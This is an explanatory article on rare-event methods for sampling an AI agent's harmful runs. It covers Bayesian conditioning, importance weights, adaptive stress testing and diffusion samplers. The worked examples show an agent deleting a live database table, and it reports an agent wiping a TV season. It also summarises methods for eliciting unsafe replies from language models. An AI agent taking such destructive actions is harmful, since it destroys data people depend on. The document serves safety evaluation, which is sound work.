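# Sampling an AI agent's runs conditioned on the agent causing harm

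## Agents, runs and what it means to condition on harm

An AI agent is a large language model that carries out a task by acting on a computer. It runs a command, reads the output, chooses the next command, and continues until it finishes or gives up. The model picks its words partly at random, so two attempts at the same task rarely go the same way. An agent that nearly always does the job well may occasionally delete something it shouldn't or send a password to a stranger. Safety researchers usually ask whether such accidents can happen and how often they do. We can also ask what an agent probably did along the way, given that it caused harm. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the study of how often rare events happen "rare event estimation" and the study of their structure "rare event exploration".

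The answer to the exploratory question is a probability distribution over the agent's possible runs on a task that end in harm, with each run as likely relative to the others as it is when the agent runs normally. The idea is older than language-model agents. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) defined this distribution for self-driving cars in simulated traffic, and *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) treated sampling from it as a problem in Bayesian statistics. The work on language models is more recent, and most of the experiments use short texts from small models, although the concern is about long runs by large models.

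### How an agent produces a run

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a policy, a rule that takes the whole history so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. The agent draws an action from those probabilities. The action changes the environment (the file system, the database, the web page, the other people on the chat channel), and the environment sends back a reply, which may also be partly random and shows only part of the environment's true state. The action and reply are added to the history, and the agent draws again. A run, also called a "trajectory" or "rollout", is the full record from the task to the end.

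Write $a_t$ for the agent's action at step $t$, $o_t$ for the reply, and $h_t$ for the history before the action, including the task. The probability of a whole run is then a product of two kinds of terms:

$$p(\text{run}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \underbrace{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}_{\text{policy}} \; \underbrace{e(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)}_{\text{environment}}$$

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) uses the same product, but with the environment's state in place of its replies. Anyone who can run the model and read its token probabilities can compute a policy term exactly, by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens (word fragments) that make up the action. The environment terms, however, are usually unknown. Nobody has a formula for the chance that a given company's backup is broken, so one can only run the environment and see what happens.

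When a model's replies are sampled at random, testing one reply per request can miss most of the requests that can get a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Each reply stood alone, with no tools or environment. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 random replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. One harmful reply in 10,000 was enough for a request to count, so the 74.0% doesn't measure how often harmful answers occur.

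### An agent that frees disk space

In an invented example, a server is running out of disk space, and an operator asks an agent to free some. The company keeps a runbook, a written procedure that lists which data is safe to remove.

The agent skips the runbook with probability 0.02. It then deletes a live database table, one that a running service depends on, with probability 0.01 if it skipped the runbook and 0.0001 if it read it. The backup is broken with probability 0.05, whatever the agent does. Suppose that a script checks the backup at the end and adds the result to the run as the last reply. A deletion with a good backup takes someone an afternoon to fix, so a run counts as harmful only if the agent deletes a live table and the backup is broken.

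Out of ten million runs, the averages come out like this:

| | Skipped the runbook | Read the runbook |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 200,000 | 9,800,000 |
| Runs that delete the live table | 2,000 | 980 |
| Runs that delete it and have a broken backup | 100 | 49 |

Something close to this seems to have happened. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) reported that an agent with access to a production server wiped the finished season of the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*. The backup system had also failed, so the editors had to recut the season from raw footage. The account of the agent's role comes from a newspaper's sources, and the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor", not AI.

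### The harm event, the base rate and the harm posterior

The harm event, $S$, is the set of runs that count as harmful under a stated yes-or-no test. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether an agent issued a combination of tool calls that deleted important data, and points out that there may be no natural score for how close a run came to such an event. The paper's own measurements, like nearly everyone's, are on texts from small models, in this case GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters. A program or another model, called a judge, applies the test to each run. In the disk-space example, the judge makes no mistakes.

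The base rate $p(S)$ is the probability that an ordinary run is harmful. It is the sum of $p(\text{run})$ over all the runs in $S$, and here it comes to

$$p(S) = (0.02 \times 0.01 + 0.98 \times 0.0001) \times 0.05 = 0.0000149,$$

or 1.49 in 100,000. That order of magnitude is not fanciful. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own internal coding runs over five months, and about 1,000 conversations set off a moderate-severity alert, many of them because staff were deliberately provoking the system. An alert is not a harm, and a monitor can miss things, so the comparison is loose.

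The harm posterior is the distribution of the agent's runs given that the harm event occurred:

$$p(\text{run} \mid S) = \frac{p(\text{run})\,\mathbf{1}[\text{run} \in S]}{p(S)}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals one when the statement in the brackets is true and zero otherwise, so every harmless run gets probability zero. Dividing by $p(S)$ makes the remaining probabilities sum to one. The result is a "posterior", the Bayesian word for a distribution updated on new information, which here is that the run ended in harm. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) calls the task of drawing from such a distribution behavior posterior sampling.

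Conditioning multiplies the probability of every harmful run by the same factor, $1/p(S)$, which is about 67,000 in the example. If one accident was twice as likely as another beforehand, it still is afterwards. This distinguishes the harm posterior from a collection of accidents that a tester has provoked by some trick, where the proportions depend on the trick, and from falsification, the engineering term for searching for any one failure. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* likewise criticizes falsification for converging on one failure and leaving out the distribution of the others.

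Applied to the example, the formula gives the share of harmful runs in which the agent skipped the runbook:

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.01 \times 0.05}{0.0000149} \approx 0.67$$

Only 2% of all runs skip the runbook, but 67% of the harmful ones do. The other 33% read it and delete the table anyway, and a tester who assumed in advance that only careless agents cause harm would never look at them. Skipping the runbook rarely leads to harm. Of the 200,000 runs that skip it, 100 are harmful, or one in 2,000, a rate that is easy to confuse with the 67% of harmful runs that skip it.

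Even a rate of 1.49 in 100,000 can add up to many harmful runs when agents are widely used. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had more than 10 million weekly users in July. If each user set one task of this kind a week, the 149 lost tables in the bottom row of the table would be a weekly total. A developer who tried the agent 2,000 times before release would have had a 97% chance of seeing no lost tables.

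### Rejection sampling

For a real agent, we have to estimate the harm posterior from samples because there are too many possible runs to list. The example has only two routes to harm because it groups together runs that differ in wording or in the order of commands. Yang and colleagues calculate that GPT-2 Small can produce about $10^{47}$ different ten-token texts. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) also concludes that exact computation is intractable for autonomous systems in general.

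Rejection sampling is the obvious way to do it. Run the agent on the task, let the judge label the result, keep the run if it is harmful and otherwise discard it, and repeat. The runs that survive are exact samples from the harm posterior, and the proof is short. On any one attempt, the chance of producing a particular run and keeping it is $p(\text{run})\,\mathbf{1}[\text{run} \in S]$. The chance that the attempt before it came to nothing is $1 - p(S)$, for the two before it $(1 - p(S))^2$, and so on. Adding up over all the attempts at which the first kept run might arrive gives

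$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-p(S))^k \, p(\text{run})\,\mathbf{1}[\text{run} \in S] = \frac{p(\text{run})\,\mathbf{1}[\text{run} \in S]}{p(S)},$$

which is the harm posterior. The method needs no access to the model's probabilities and no knowledge of the environment's. It doesn't even need to know $p(S)$.

The trouble is that getting one harmful run takes $1/p(S)$ attempts on average, which here is about 67,000, and one time in twenty it takes more than 200,000. At ten minutes a run, the average is about 466 days of agent time. Estimating the 67% to within about five percentage points (one standard error) takes 100 harmful runs, or about 6.7 million attempts. Estimating the base rate is no easier. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the number of labelled runs needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the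 failure rate. In its experiments, 2,000 runs per model typically produced no failures, which is too few to estimate the rate.

Rejection sampling is thus the standard for judging every other method, but when harm is rare, it takes too much compute for almost anyone to use it on agents. It is still feasible for short texts from a small model, which largely explains why the experiments use them.

### Importance weights and the two KL divergences

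An investigator can find harmful runs in fewer samples by drawing from a proposal, $q$, which is a different distribution over runs that produces harm more often. Suppose someone adds a line to the agent's instructions saying that the matter is urgent, and the agent now skips the runbook half the time but otherwise behaves as before. Harm then occurs about once in 4,000 runs, 17 times as often as it did. But 99% of these harmful runs skipped the runbook, compared with 67% of harmful runs under the original instructions. An investigator who took the new sample at face value would conclude that skipping the runbook accounts for nearly all the harm.

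The importance weight corrects for this. It is a run's probability under the original agent divided by its probability under the proposal:

$$w(\text{run}) = \frac{p(\text{run})}{q(\text{run})} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_q(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

where $\pi_q$ is the proposal's policy. The environment terms have dropped out, since they are the same above and below the line so long as both agents work in the same environment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes this cancellation, and it is a great convenience, because the unknown half of the product never has to be known. Reinforcement-learning researchers have long used the same ratio to evaluate one policy on data collected from another, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

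In the example, a run that skipped the runbook gets weight 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and one that read it gets 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. If 99 of 100 harmful runs from the hurried agent skipped the runbook and one read it, the 99 have a total weight of 3.96 and the one has 1.96. The weighted share of runs that skipped is then 67%, which is correct, but a single run has a third of the total weight. About 37% of batches of 100 harmful runs from this agent would contain no run that read the runbook. The weighted share would then be 100%, and nothing in the batch would reveal the error.

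The correction works only if the proposal has some chance of producing every harmful run that the original agent could produce. Angell and colleagues require the proposal to be able to produce every run the original can, but Yang and colleagues require this only for harmful runs when estimating harm. The weight is also a product over steps, so a ratio of just 1.1 at each of 200 steps multiplies out to about 190 million. The variance of the weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps, a problem that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls the curse of horizon and that would be most severe for long agent runs.

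How far a proposal's harmful runs are from the true ones is a question with two standard answers, both of them Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences. Let $p_S$ be the harm posterior and $q_S$ the proposal restricted to its own harmful runs in the same way. Then

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, q_S) = \sum_{\text{run} \in S} p_S(\text{run}) \log \frac{p_S(\text{run})}{q_S(\text{run})}$$

$$\text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(q_S \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_{\text{run} \in S} q_S(\text{run}) \log \frac{q_S(\text{run})}{p_S(\text{run})}$$

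Both divergences are zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The forward divergence averages over the true harmful runs and is large when the sampler hardly ever produces some of them. The reverse divergence averages over the sampler's runs and is large when the sampler often produces accidents that the original agent would almost never cause.

For the hurried agent, the forward divergence is 0.89 and the reverse divergence is 0.35, in natural-log units. If the proposal always skips the runbook, the reverse divergence rises only to 0.40, because every harmful run it produces is also an ordinary accident for the original agent. The forward divergence becomes infinite, because the proposal can no longer produce a third of the true accidents. The forward divergence is also harder to measure, because it is an average over true harmful runs, and each of those takes 67,000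 attempts to obtain.

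## Typical failures, the most likely failure and the chance of failure

Engineers were testing aircraft and self-driving cars for rare failures long before language models could run commands. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes three tasks in this kind of testing. Falsification is the search for any failure, most-likely failure analysis is the search for the most probable one, and failure probability estimation measures the overall probability of failure, which is the base rate. The harm posterior is used for a fourth task, finding what share of failures happens in each way.

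The most likely failure may not be a typical one, even for the agent that frees disk space. Suppose that the agent has 50 equally likely ways of doing the job when it skips the runbook, but always takes the same steps when it reads the runbook. The harmful runs that skip the runbook have a total probability of 10 in a million, so each has a probability of 0.2 in a million. The one harmful run that reads the runbook has a probability of 4.9 in a million, about 25 times as high, so it is the most likely failure even though most failures skip the runbook.

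| Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|
| Can the agent cause harm? | Yes, and any of the 51 harmful runs proves it |
| Which single harmful run is most probable? | The one that reads the runbook |
| How probable is harm overall? | 14.9 in a million |
| What are harmful runs typically like? | 67% of them skip the runbook |

An investigator who saw only the most probable harmful run would think that the accidents happen to careful agents, and would miss the 67% in which the agent skips the runbook. Which run is most probable also depends on how many variants each route has. If the careful agent's steps varied too, over 100 equally likely variants, the most probable harmful run would be one that skips the runbook. The 67% would stay the same, because splitting a route into variants doesn't change its total probability.

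The problem gets worse as runs get longer. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But 100 tosses will almost certainly produce a mixed sequence, because there are so many more of them. An agent's run may be thousands of tokens long, so its most probable harmful run could look very different from the harmful runs that actually occur.

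Falsification can also mislead simply because it ignores probability. In a two-car simulation in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, the other driver sometimes braked, sped up or signalled unexpectedly. Making all these actions equally likely raised the collision rate from 0.8% to 5.0%. But the average log-likelihood of the other driver's behavior in collisions fell from −0.31 to −5.29, so most of the collisions found this way depended on driving that would hardly ever happen.

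The base rate and the harm posterior are also separate pieces of information. If every kind of harm in the disk-space example became 100 times rarer, 67% of the harmful runs would still skip the runbook.

Interest in the distribution of failures grew out of the effort to estimate their probability. The harm posterior is the ideal proposal for that job. Every run drawn from it has the same importance weight,

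$$\frac{p(\text{run})}{p(\text{run} \mid S)} = p(S),$$

so a single draw would give the base rate exactly. The catch is that one has to know the base rate already to calculate the weight. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation* noted this property in April 2020 and made the distribution itself the thing to estimate. The survey by Corso and colleagues appeared a month later and still listed only the three older tasks.

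### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that some failure is always possible for a self-driving car, since an oncoming car can swerve into its lane at the last moment. The paper therefore looks for the most likely failure rather than just any failure.

Their method treats the test as a game against the system. A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error to collect reward, plays the environment. At each step it chooses the disturbances, meaning the random inputs that the system has to cope with, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors and the behavior of other drivers. Its reward for choosing disturbance $x_t$ when the simulation is in state $z_t$ is

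$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends safely} \\ \log p(x_t \mid z_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a bonus and $d$ is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failure. The sum of the log-probabilities is the log of their product, so the adversary loses reward whenever it relies on something improbable. If the bonus is large enough, the highest total reward goes to the most probable run that ends in failure.

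Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. They had the software only as a compiled program whose internal state they couldn't read, so their search chose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator and replayed a sequence of seeds to return to an earlier point. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the approach to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than the tree search used for aircraft. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) tested the version of ACAS X for small drones, and their trained adversary caused a near-collision in 97% of its attempts.

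An adversary can have a high success rate and still find the same failure repeatedly. Once it has found a failure, the reward pushes it only towards a more probable one, so a perfect optimizer would return the same run every time. In the disk-space example, it would always return the run in which the agent reads the runbook. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the method tends to rediscover the same types of failure, and to find failures that the car couldn't have avoided. They added knowledge about driving to the reward and found a larger and more varied set of failures. But rewarding variety doesn't make each kind of failure appear as often as it would in ordinary driving.

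Lipkis and Agogino argue that the adversary can learn several kinds of failure, because it learns a policy that responds to the state of the simulation and can reach different failures from different states. They still describe its solutions as the mode, or peak, of the failure distribution. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) likewise concludes that falsification by optimization or reinforcement learning usually covers a limited part of the failure space.

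### Failure as evidence in a Bayesian calculation

In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer try to sample from the whole distribution of failures instead of searching for a best one. Their method has four steps.

They first put all the randomness of the simulation into a list of disturbances, $x$, with a known probability density $p(x)$. Given $x$, the simulation always runs the same way.

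Next they condition on failure, which gives every safe run probability zero. A sampler that starts from a safe run therefore has no information about which way to move, because a run that comes slightly closer to failure without failing also has probability zero.

The third step is to smooth the boundary. They assume that one can calculate a distance to failure, $\Delta(x)$, which is zero for a failed run and positive for a safe one, and they replace the target with

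$$\log \tilde{p}(x) = \log p(x) - \frac{\Delta(x)^2}{2\varepsilon} + \text{constant}.$$

The extra term is zero for every failed run, so failed runs keep their correct proportions. Near misses stay in the target distribution with a penalty, and one can discard them after sampling. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a run that misses failure by 0.3 units keeps about 1% of its density. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the target more accurate but steeper, and values from 0.01 to 0.1 worked well in the paper's experiments.

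The last step is to sample with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current list of disturbances as a ball on a landscape that is lowest where the density is highest. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, uses gradients to follow its path, and then accepts or rejects the point it reaches. The acceptance rule ensures that, in the long run, the ball visits each region in proportion to its probability. Computing the gradients requires differentiating through the whole simulation, including the controller under test. A single chain of these moves can get stuck around one kind of failure, so the researchers ran several chains from different starting points.

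They tried the method on three simulated systems:

- A neural network balances a pendulum upright against random twists for five seconds. Failure is a tilt of 0.5 radians, beyond which the motor is too weak to recover.
- A car approaches a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The disturbances are errors in the car's sensors and changes in the pedestrian's pace, and failure is a collision.
- A lunar lander descends with noisy instruments. Failure is a touchdown faster than 6 meters per second.

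The comparison methods were ordinary simulation and Particle Gibbs, a sampler that doesn't use gradients. The table gives the share of each method's samples that ended in failure.

| | Pendulum | Pedestrian | Lunar lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 98% | 78% | 16% |
| Particle Gibbs | 0.02% | 17% | 0.024% |
| Ordinary simulation | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.003% |
| Number of chains (Hamiltonian) | 10 | 20 | 30 |

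The gradients made each sample more expensive. The lander's 30,000 samples took 375 minutes, compared with 13 minutes of ordinary simulation.

The samples also included kinds of failure that the other methods missed. In the more likely pedestrian collisions, sensor noise made the car misjudge the pedestrian's distance or speed. In some rarer ones, the car stopped properly and the pedestrian walked into it, which raises the question of whether the test should count that as the car's failure. In the most likely lander crash, the altitude reading was slightly too low early on and then too high when the lander needed more thrust.

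It is less clear whether the samples had the right proportions. The researchers measured how widely the failures were spread over the space of disturbances, and a sampler can score well on that by finding many improbable failures. Failures from ordinary simulation are exact samples, so they offer a rough check. For the pendulum, about 30 exact failures had an average log-likelihood of −18.4, compared with −24.7 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which suggests the sampler produced improbable failures too often. For the pedestrian, the sampler's failures were instead more likely on average than the exact ones, at −2.0 compared with −12.1 for about ten exact failures.

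Using several chains could distort the proportions. If ten chains of equal length each got stuck around one kind of failure, the mix of failures in the final sample would depend on where the chains started. In the disk-space example, five chains stuck around each of the two accidents would give a 50–50 split instead of 67–33.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, removed the need for gradients through the simulator. They use a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise step by step into something that resembles its training data. Their model generates lists of disturbances, and it takes as input how close to failure the resulting run should come.

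The model first trains on ordinary disturbances. It then generates a batch of disturbances meant to land between the current threshold and failure. The simulator measures how close each run came to failure, and the algorithm tightens the threshold to keep the most dangerous runs (half of the batch in most of the experiments). The model then trains on all the data collected so far that meets the threshold. The cycle repeats until the threshold reaches failure.

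The five test problems ranged from a two-dimensional toy example to an F-16's ground collision avoidance system, which had 1,200 disturbance values per run. This time the researchers compared the samples with true failures, which they collected by simulating each system until it had failed 1,000 times. For a lunar lander that failed about once in 1.8 million runs, this took two billion simulations, or 520 days on a single processor core.

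Coverage and density measure how well the generated failures agree with the true ones. Coverage is the fraction of true failures that have at least one generated failure nearby. Density is the extent to which generated failures fall where true failures are common, and it can exceed one.

| Problem | Method | Samples that fail | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Diffusion | 67% | 0.65 | 0.88 |
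| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| F-16 | Diffusion | 69% | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.16 | 0.002 |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing produced failures more reliably than the diffusion model did, but only 3% of the true failures were close to any it produced. This result shows, in an actual search, the difference between finding the most likely failure and finding the typical ones.

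The diffusion model's high scores are still weaker evidence than they look. Both measures define "nearby" by the distance to a true failure's five nearest neighbors, which is shorter where true failures are crowded and longer where they are sparse. A sampler could therefore score close to one on both measures even if it produced two separate kinds of failure equally often when the true split was 67–33. The training procedure also doesn't use importance weights, so it doesn't guarantee the right split.

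The 2024 method assumes that every run begins from the same state, but Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained models that accept any initial positions and speeds of two cars at an intersection. In the rarest of their four scenarios, ordinary simulation took 707 million runs to find 1,028 collisions, while 21% of the diffusion model's samples were collisions, with coverage of 0.80. In the other three, at most 1.6% of the samples were collisions, and coverage fell as low as 0.43. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes a compressed sampler that helps a car plan around possible collisions.

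*Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) uses adaptive stress testing to find the most likely failure, then starts a sampler there. The sampler, which needs no gradients, proposes random changes to the disturbances and rejects any change that prevents the failure. In one example, a drone fails if random gusts push it down 15 meters in five steps, which has a probability of $9.9 \times 10^{-12}$. A related procedure estimated this probability as $8.6 \times 10^{-12}$ from about ten million simulations, whereas ordinary simulation would need about 100 billion to produce one failure. The most likely failure here is a steady drop of three meters a step, and it was a good starting point because typical failures vary only slightly around it. If there are several unrelated kinds of failure, a sampler that starts at the most likely one might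 take a very long time to reach the others.

### What language agents lack

These methods rely on things, most obviously gradients, that a vehicle simulator provides and an agent at a command line usually doesn't. A command is made of discrete tokens, so it can't be changed by a tiny amount, and shells and databases don't provide derivatives. Even for vehicles, *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* recommends its approach only where gradients take fairly little compute.

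A distance to failure is harder to do without, because the gradient-free methods use one too. The distance between two aircraft can be measured in feet, but it is unclear how close an agent that has just listed the tables in a database is to deleting one. Lee and colleagues allow for a fixed penalty when no miss distance exists, but that penalty is the same for a near miss as for an uneventful run. Some researchers have built graded scores for language models' outputs, but a score can guide a search only if it rises before the harm occurs.

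The methods also require a probability for each disturbance. Vehicle engineers usually choose these probabilities themselves, often as bell curves of a convenient width, and the proportions of the different failures depend on the choice. With a language agent, a tester can often read the model's token probabilities instead of choosing them, but cannot read the probabilities of what the environment does.

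*ASTPrompter* (2024) applies adaptive stress testing to language models, using their known token probabilities. It trains one model to write prompts that are likely as text and that elicit unsafe replies from another model. The experiments use short exchanges without tools or an environment, and the method still searches for likely failures rather than sampling all failures in proportion to their probability.

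## Control as inference, and how it confuses choice with luck

Reinforcement learning is usually a search for the actions that will earn an agent the most reward. In control as inference, researchers instead assume that the agent has already done well and infer which actions it probably took. Inferring what an agent did, given that it caused harm, is the same kind of problem, and researchers have been working on the mathematics since the 1990s. One flaw they have found is that when the environment is partly random, selecting runs by their outcome selects for luck as well as for the agent's choices, so harmful runs show bad luck as well as bad choices.

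### From rewards to conditioned runs

Levine adds a yes-or-no variable to each step of a run and calls it "optimality". If the step earns reward $r_t$, the variable is true with probability $\exp(r_t)$. Conditioning on its being true at every step multiplies the run's probability by all of these exponentials, and their product is the exponential of the total reward:

$$p(\text{run} \mid \text{optimal}) \propto p(\text{run}) \, \exp\Big(\sum_t r_t\Big)$$

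Levine gives every action the same prior probability. Here the prior is the agent's own policy, so $p(\text{run})$ is the ordinary probability of the run. Strictly, the rewards have to be zero or negative because a probability can't exceed one, but subtracting the same constant from every run's total reward doesn't change the normalized distribution.

To get from reward to harm, give every harmful run a total reward of $R$ and every harmless run zero. The result is a softened harm posterior:

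$$p_R(\text{run}) = \frac{p(\text{run}) \, e^{R \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{run} \in S]}}{1 - p(S) + p(S)\, e^{R}}$$

The reward multiplies the weight of every harmful run by the same factor, $e^R$, so their relative proportions don't change. The harmless runs stay in the distribution, but their share shrinks. For the agent that frees disk space, a reward of 10 multiplies the weight of each harmful run by about 22,000, which raises the harmful share from 0.0015% to 25%. A reward of 11.1 raises it to half, and a reward of 20 to 99.99%. As $R$ grows without limit, the distribution approaches the harm posterior.

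Suppose an alarm sounds in every harmful run and, by mistake, in one harmless run out of 22,000. The runs that set it off have the same distribution that a reward of 10 produces.

The exponential is a convention, and the framework also allows a strict threshold on reward. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) points out that some well-known planning algorithms differ only in this choice. The cross-entropy method counts a run as optimal if its reward passes a threshold, while model predictive path integral control uses the exponential.

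Levine finds the conditioned policy by working backward from the end of the run and calculating, at each point, the probability that the rest will go well. With harm in place of reward, this probability becomes the prefix harm probability, the chance that a run ends in harm given what has happened so far.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Many developers train language models towards a distribution of this form, whether or not they think of it that way. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, made the connection for language models. They consider a model $\pi_0$ that writes a whole text $x$ and receives a reward $r(x)$. If training maximized reward alone, the ideal result would be a model that writes the single highest-scoring text every time. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original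 model, and maximize

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[r(x)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $q$ is the model in training and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Define the target distribution

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x) \, e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting the terms gives

$$J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

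The first term doesn't depend on $q$. The divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when $q = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible result of training. With a reward of 1 for harmful texts and $\beta = 0.1$, $\pi^*$ is the softened harm posterior with $R = 10$. Korbak and colleagues also describe a version with a yes-or-no condition. If that condition were harm, $\pi^*$ would be exactly the harm posterior.

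In principle, a tester could copy a language model, reward the copy for writing harmful texts, and end up with a sampler that writes them with the same relative frequencies as the original model. Real training may fall well short of that, because it minimizes the reverse KL divergence, which penalizes a sampler only slightly for missing a whole kind of harm. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that results about the ideal endpoint of training only suggest what happens in practice, where an explicit KL penalty often does little more than stopping training early would.

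The proof also assumes that $q$ can be any distribution. That is reasonable for text, because the model chooses every word, but an agent chooses only its own actions.

### When the environment is random too

In this example, the disk-space agent has just skipped the runbook. It deletes the live table with probability 0.01, and the backup is broken with probability 0.05. The reward is 10 if both happen and zero otherwise.

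Exact conditioning multiplies the weight of each outcome by the exponential of its reward. The total weight of the outcomes in which the agent deletes the table is

$$0.01 \times (0.05 \times e^{10} + 0.95 \times e^{0}) \approx 11.02,$$

and the outcomes in which it doesn't have weight 0.99. The probability of deletion is therefore 11.02/12.01, or 0.92.

The alternative is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and change only the agent's policy, choosing the one that maximizes average reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the agent's usual behavior. A deletion earns $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$ on average, so its weight is $0.01 \times e^{0.5} \approx 0.0165$. The weight of not deleting is still 0.99, so the probability of deletion is only about 0.016.

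| After skipping the runbook | Ordinary runs | Exact conditioning | Environment held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the table | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.016 |
| Backup is broken, if it deletes | 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.05 |
| Both happen | 0.0005 | 0.92 | 0.0008 |

The gap arises because the two methods average and exponentiate the reward in different orders. Exact conditioning averages the exponential of the reward over good and broken backups, which gives about 1,102. The fixed-environment calculation takes the exponential of the average reward, which gives 1.65. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) shows the same discrepancy in a choice between two actions that each give a reward of one or zero at random.

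Exact conditioning gives a much higher figure because it changes the backup as well as the agent. Levine says this assumes the agent has some control over its environment, and warns that a policy built this way takes extreme risks whenever they have some chance of succeeding. *Reinforcement Learning* calls the problem optimism bias. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018), which replaces rewards with events that either happen or don't, also finds that direct inference is optimistic and seeks risk. How much this matters depends on how random the environment is. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the usual kinds of inference are adequate for planning only when the environment has little randomness.

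Exact conditioning is still the right way to describe harmful runs, because the backup really was broken in every one of them. But the 0.92 doesn't describe how the agent behaves. An agent that copied its choices from these runs would delete the table 92% of the time but cause harm only 4.6% of the time, because the backup would still work in 19 cases out of 20.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, warns against confusing choice with luck. Selecting successful runs also selects for "lucky draws" from the environment, and an agent that imitates the actions in those runs cannot re-create the luck. In a deterministic environment, the imitating agent's runs match the selected ones. Russo's example of such an environment is a language model generating text, so experiments on short texts cannot reveal this problem.

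Russo also shows how to measure how much a choice mattered. In one example, a player picks each of two slot machines half the time. One pays out 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. Among winning plays, the share on the better machine rises only from 50% to 50.5%, because winning is nearly all luck. Russo proves that the size of this shift at any point in a run, measured by the chi-squared divergence, equals the relative variation in success rates between the actions available there. Similarly, if an agent acts nearly the same way at some point in harmful runs as in ordinary ones, its choice there made little difference, and the harm came from luck or from choices at other points. By contrast, after the disk-space agent skips the runbook, it deletes the table in 1% of ordinary runs and 100% of harmful ones.

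### Different accidents from the same agent

Because the harm posterior includes luck, it can change even when the agent's behavior stays the same. Suppose the company connects the runbook to an automatic repair, so that opening it cuts the chance of a broken backup from 0.05 to 0.001. The agent has no information about the repair, so it still skips the runbook in 2% of runs and deletes the table as often as before, whether or not it opens the runbook.

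| Harmful runs out of ten million | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped the runbook | 100 | 100 |
| Read the runbook | 49 | 1 |
| Share that skipped | 67% | 99% |

The company made careful runs safer, so nearly all the remaining accidents come from careless runs. An investigator who compared accidents from before and after the change might wrongly conclude that the agent had become more careless.

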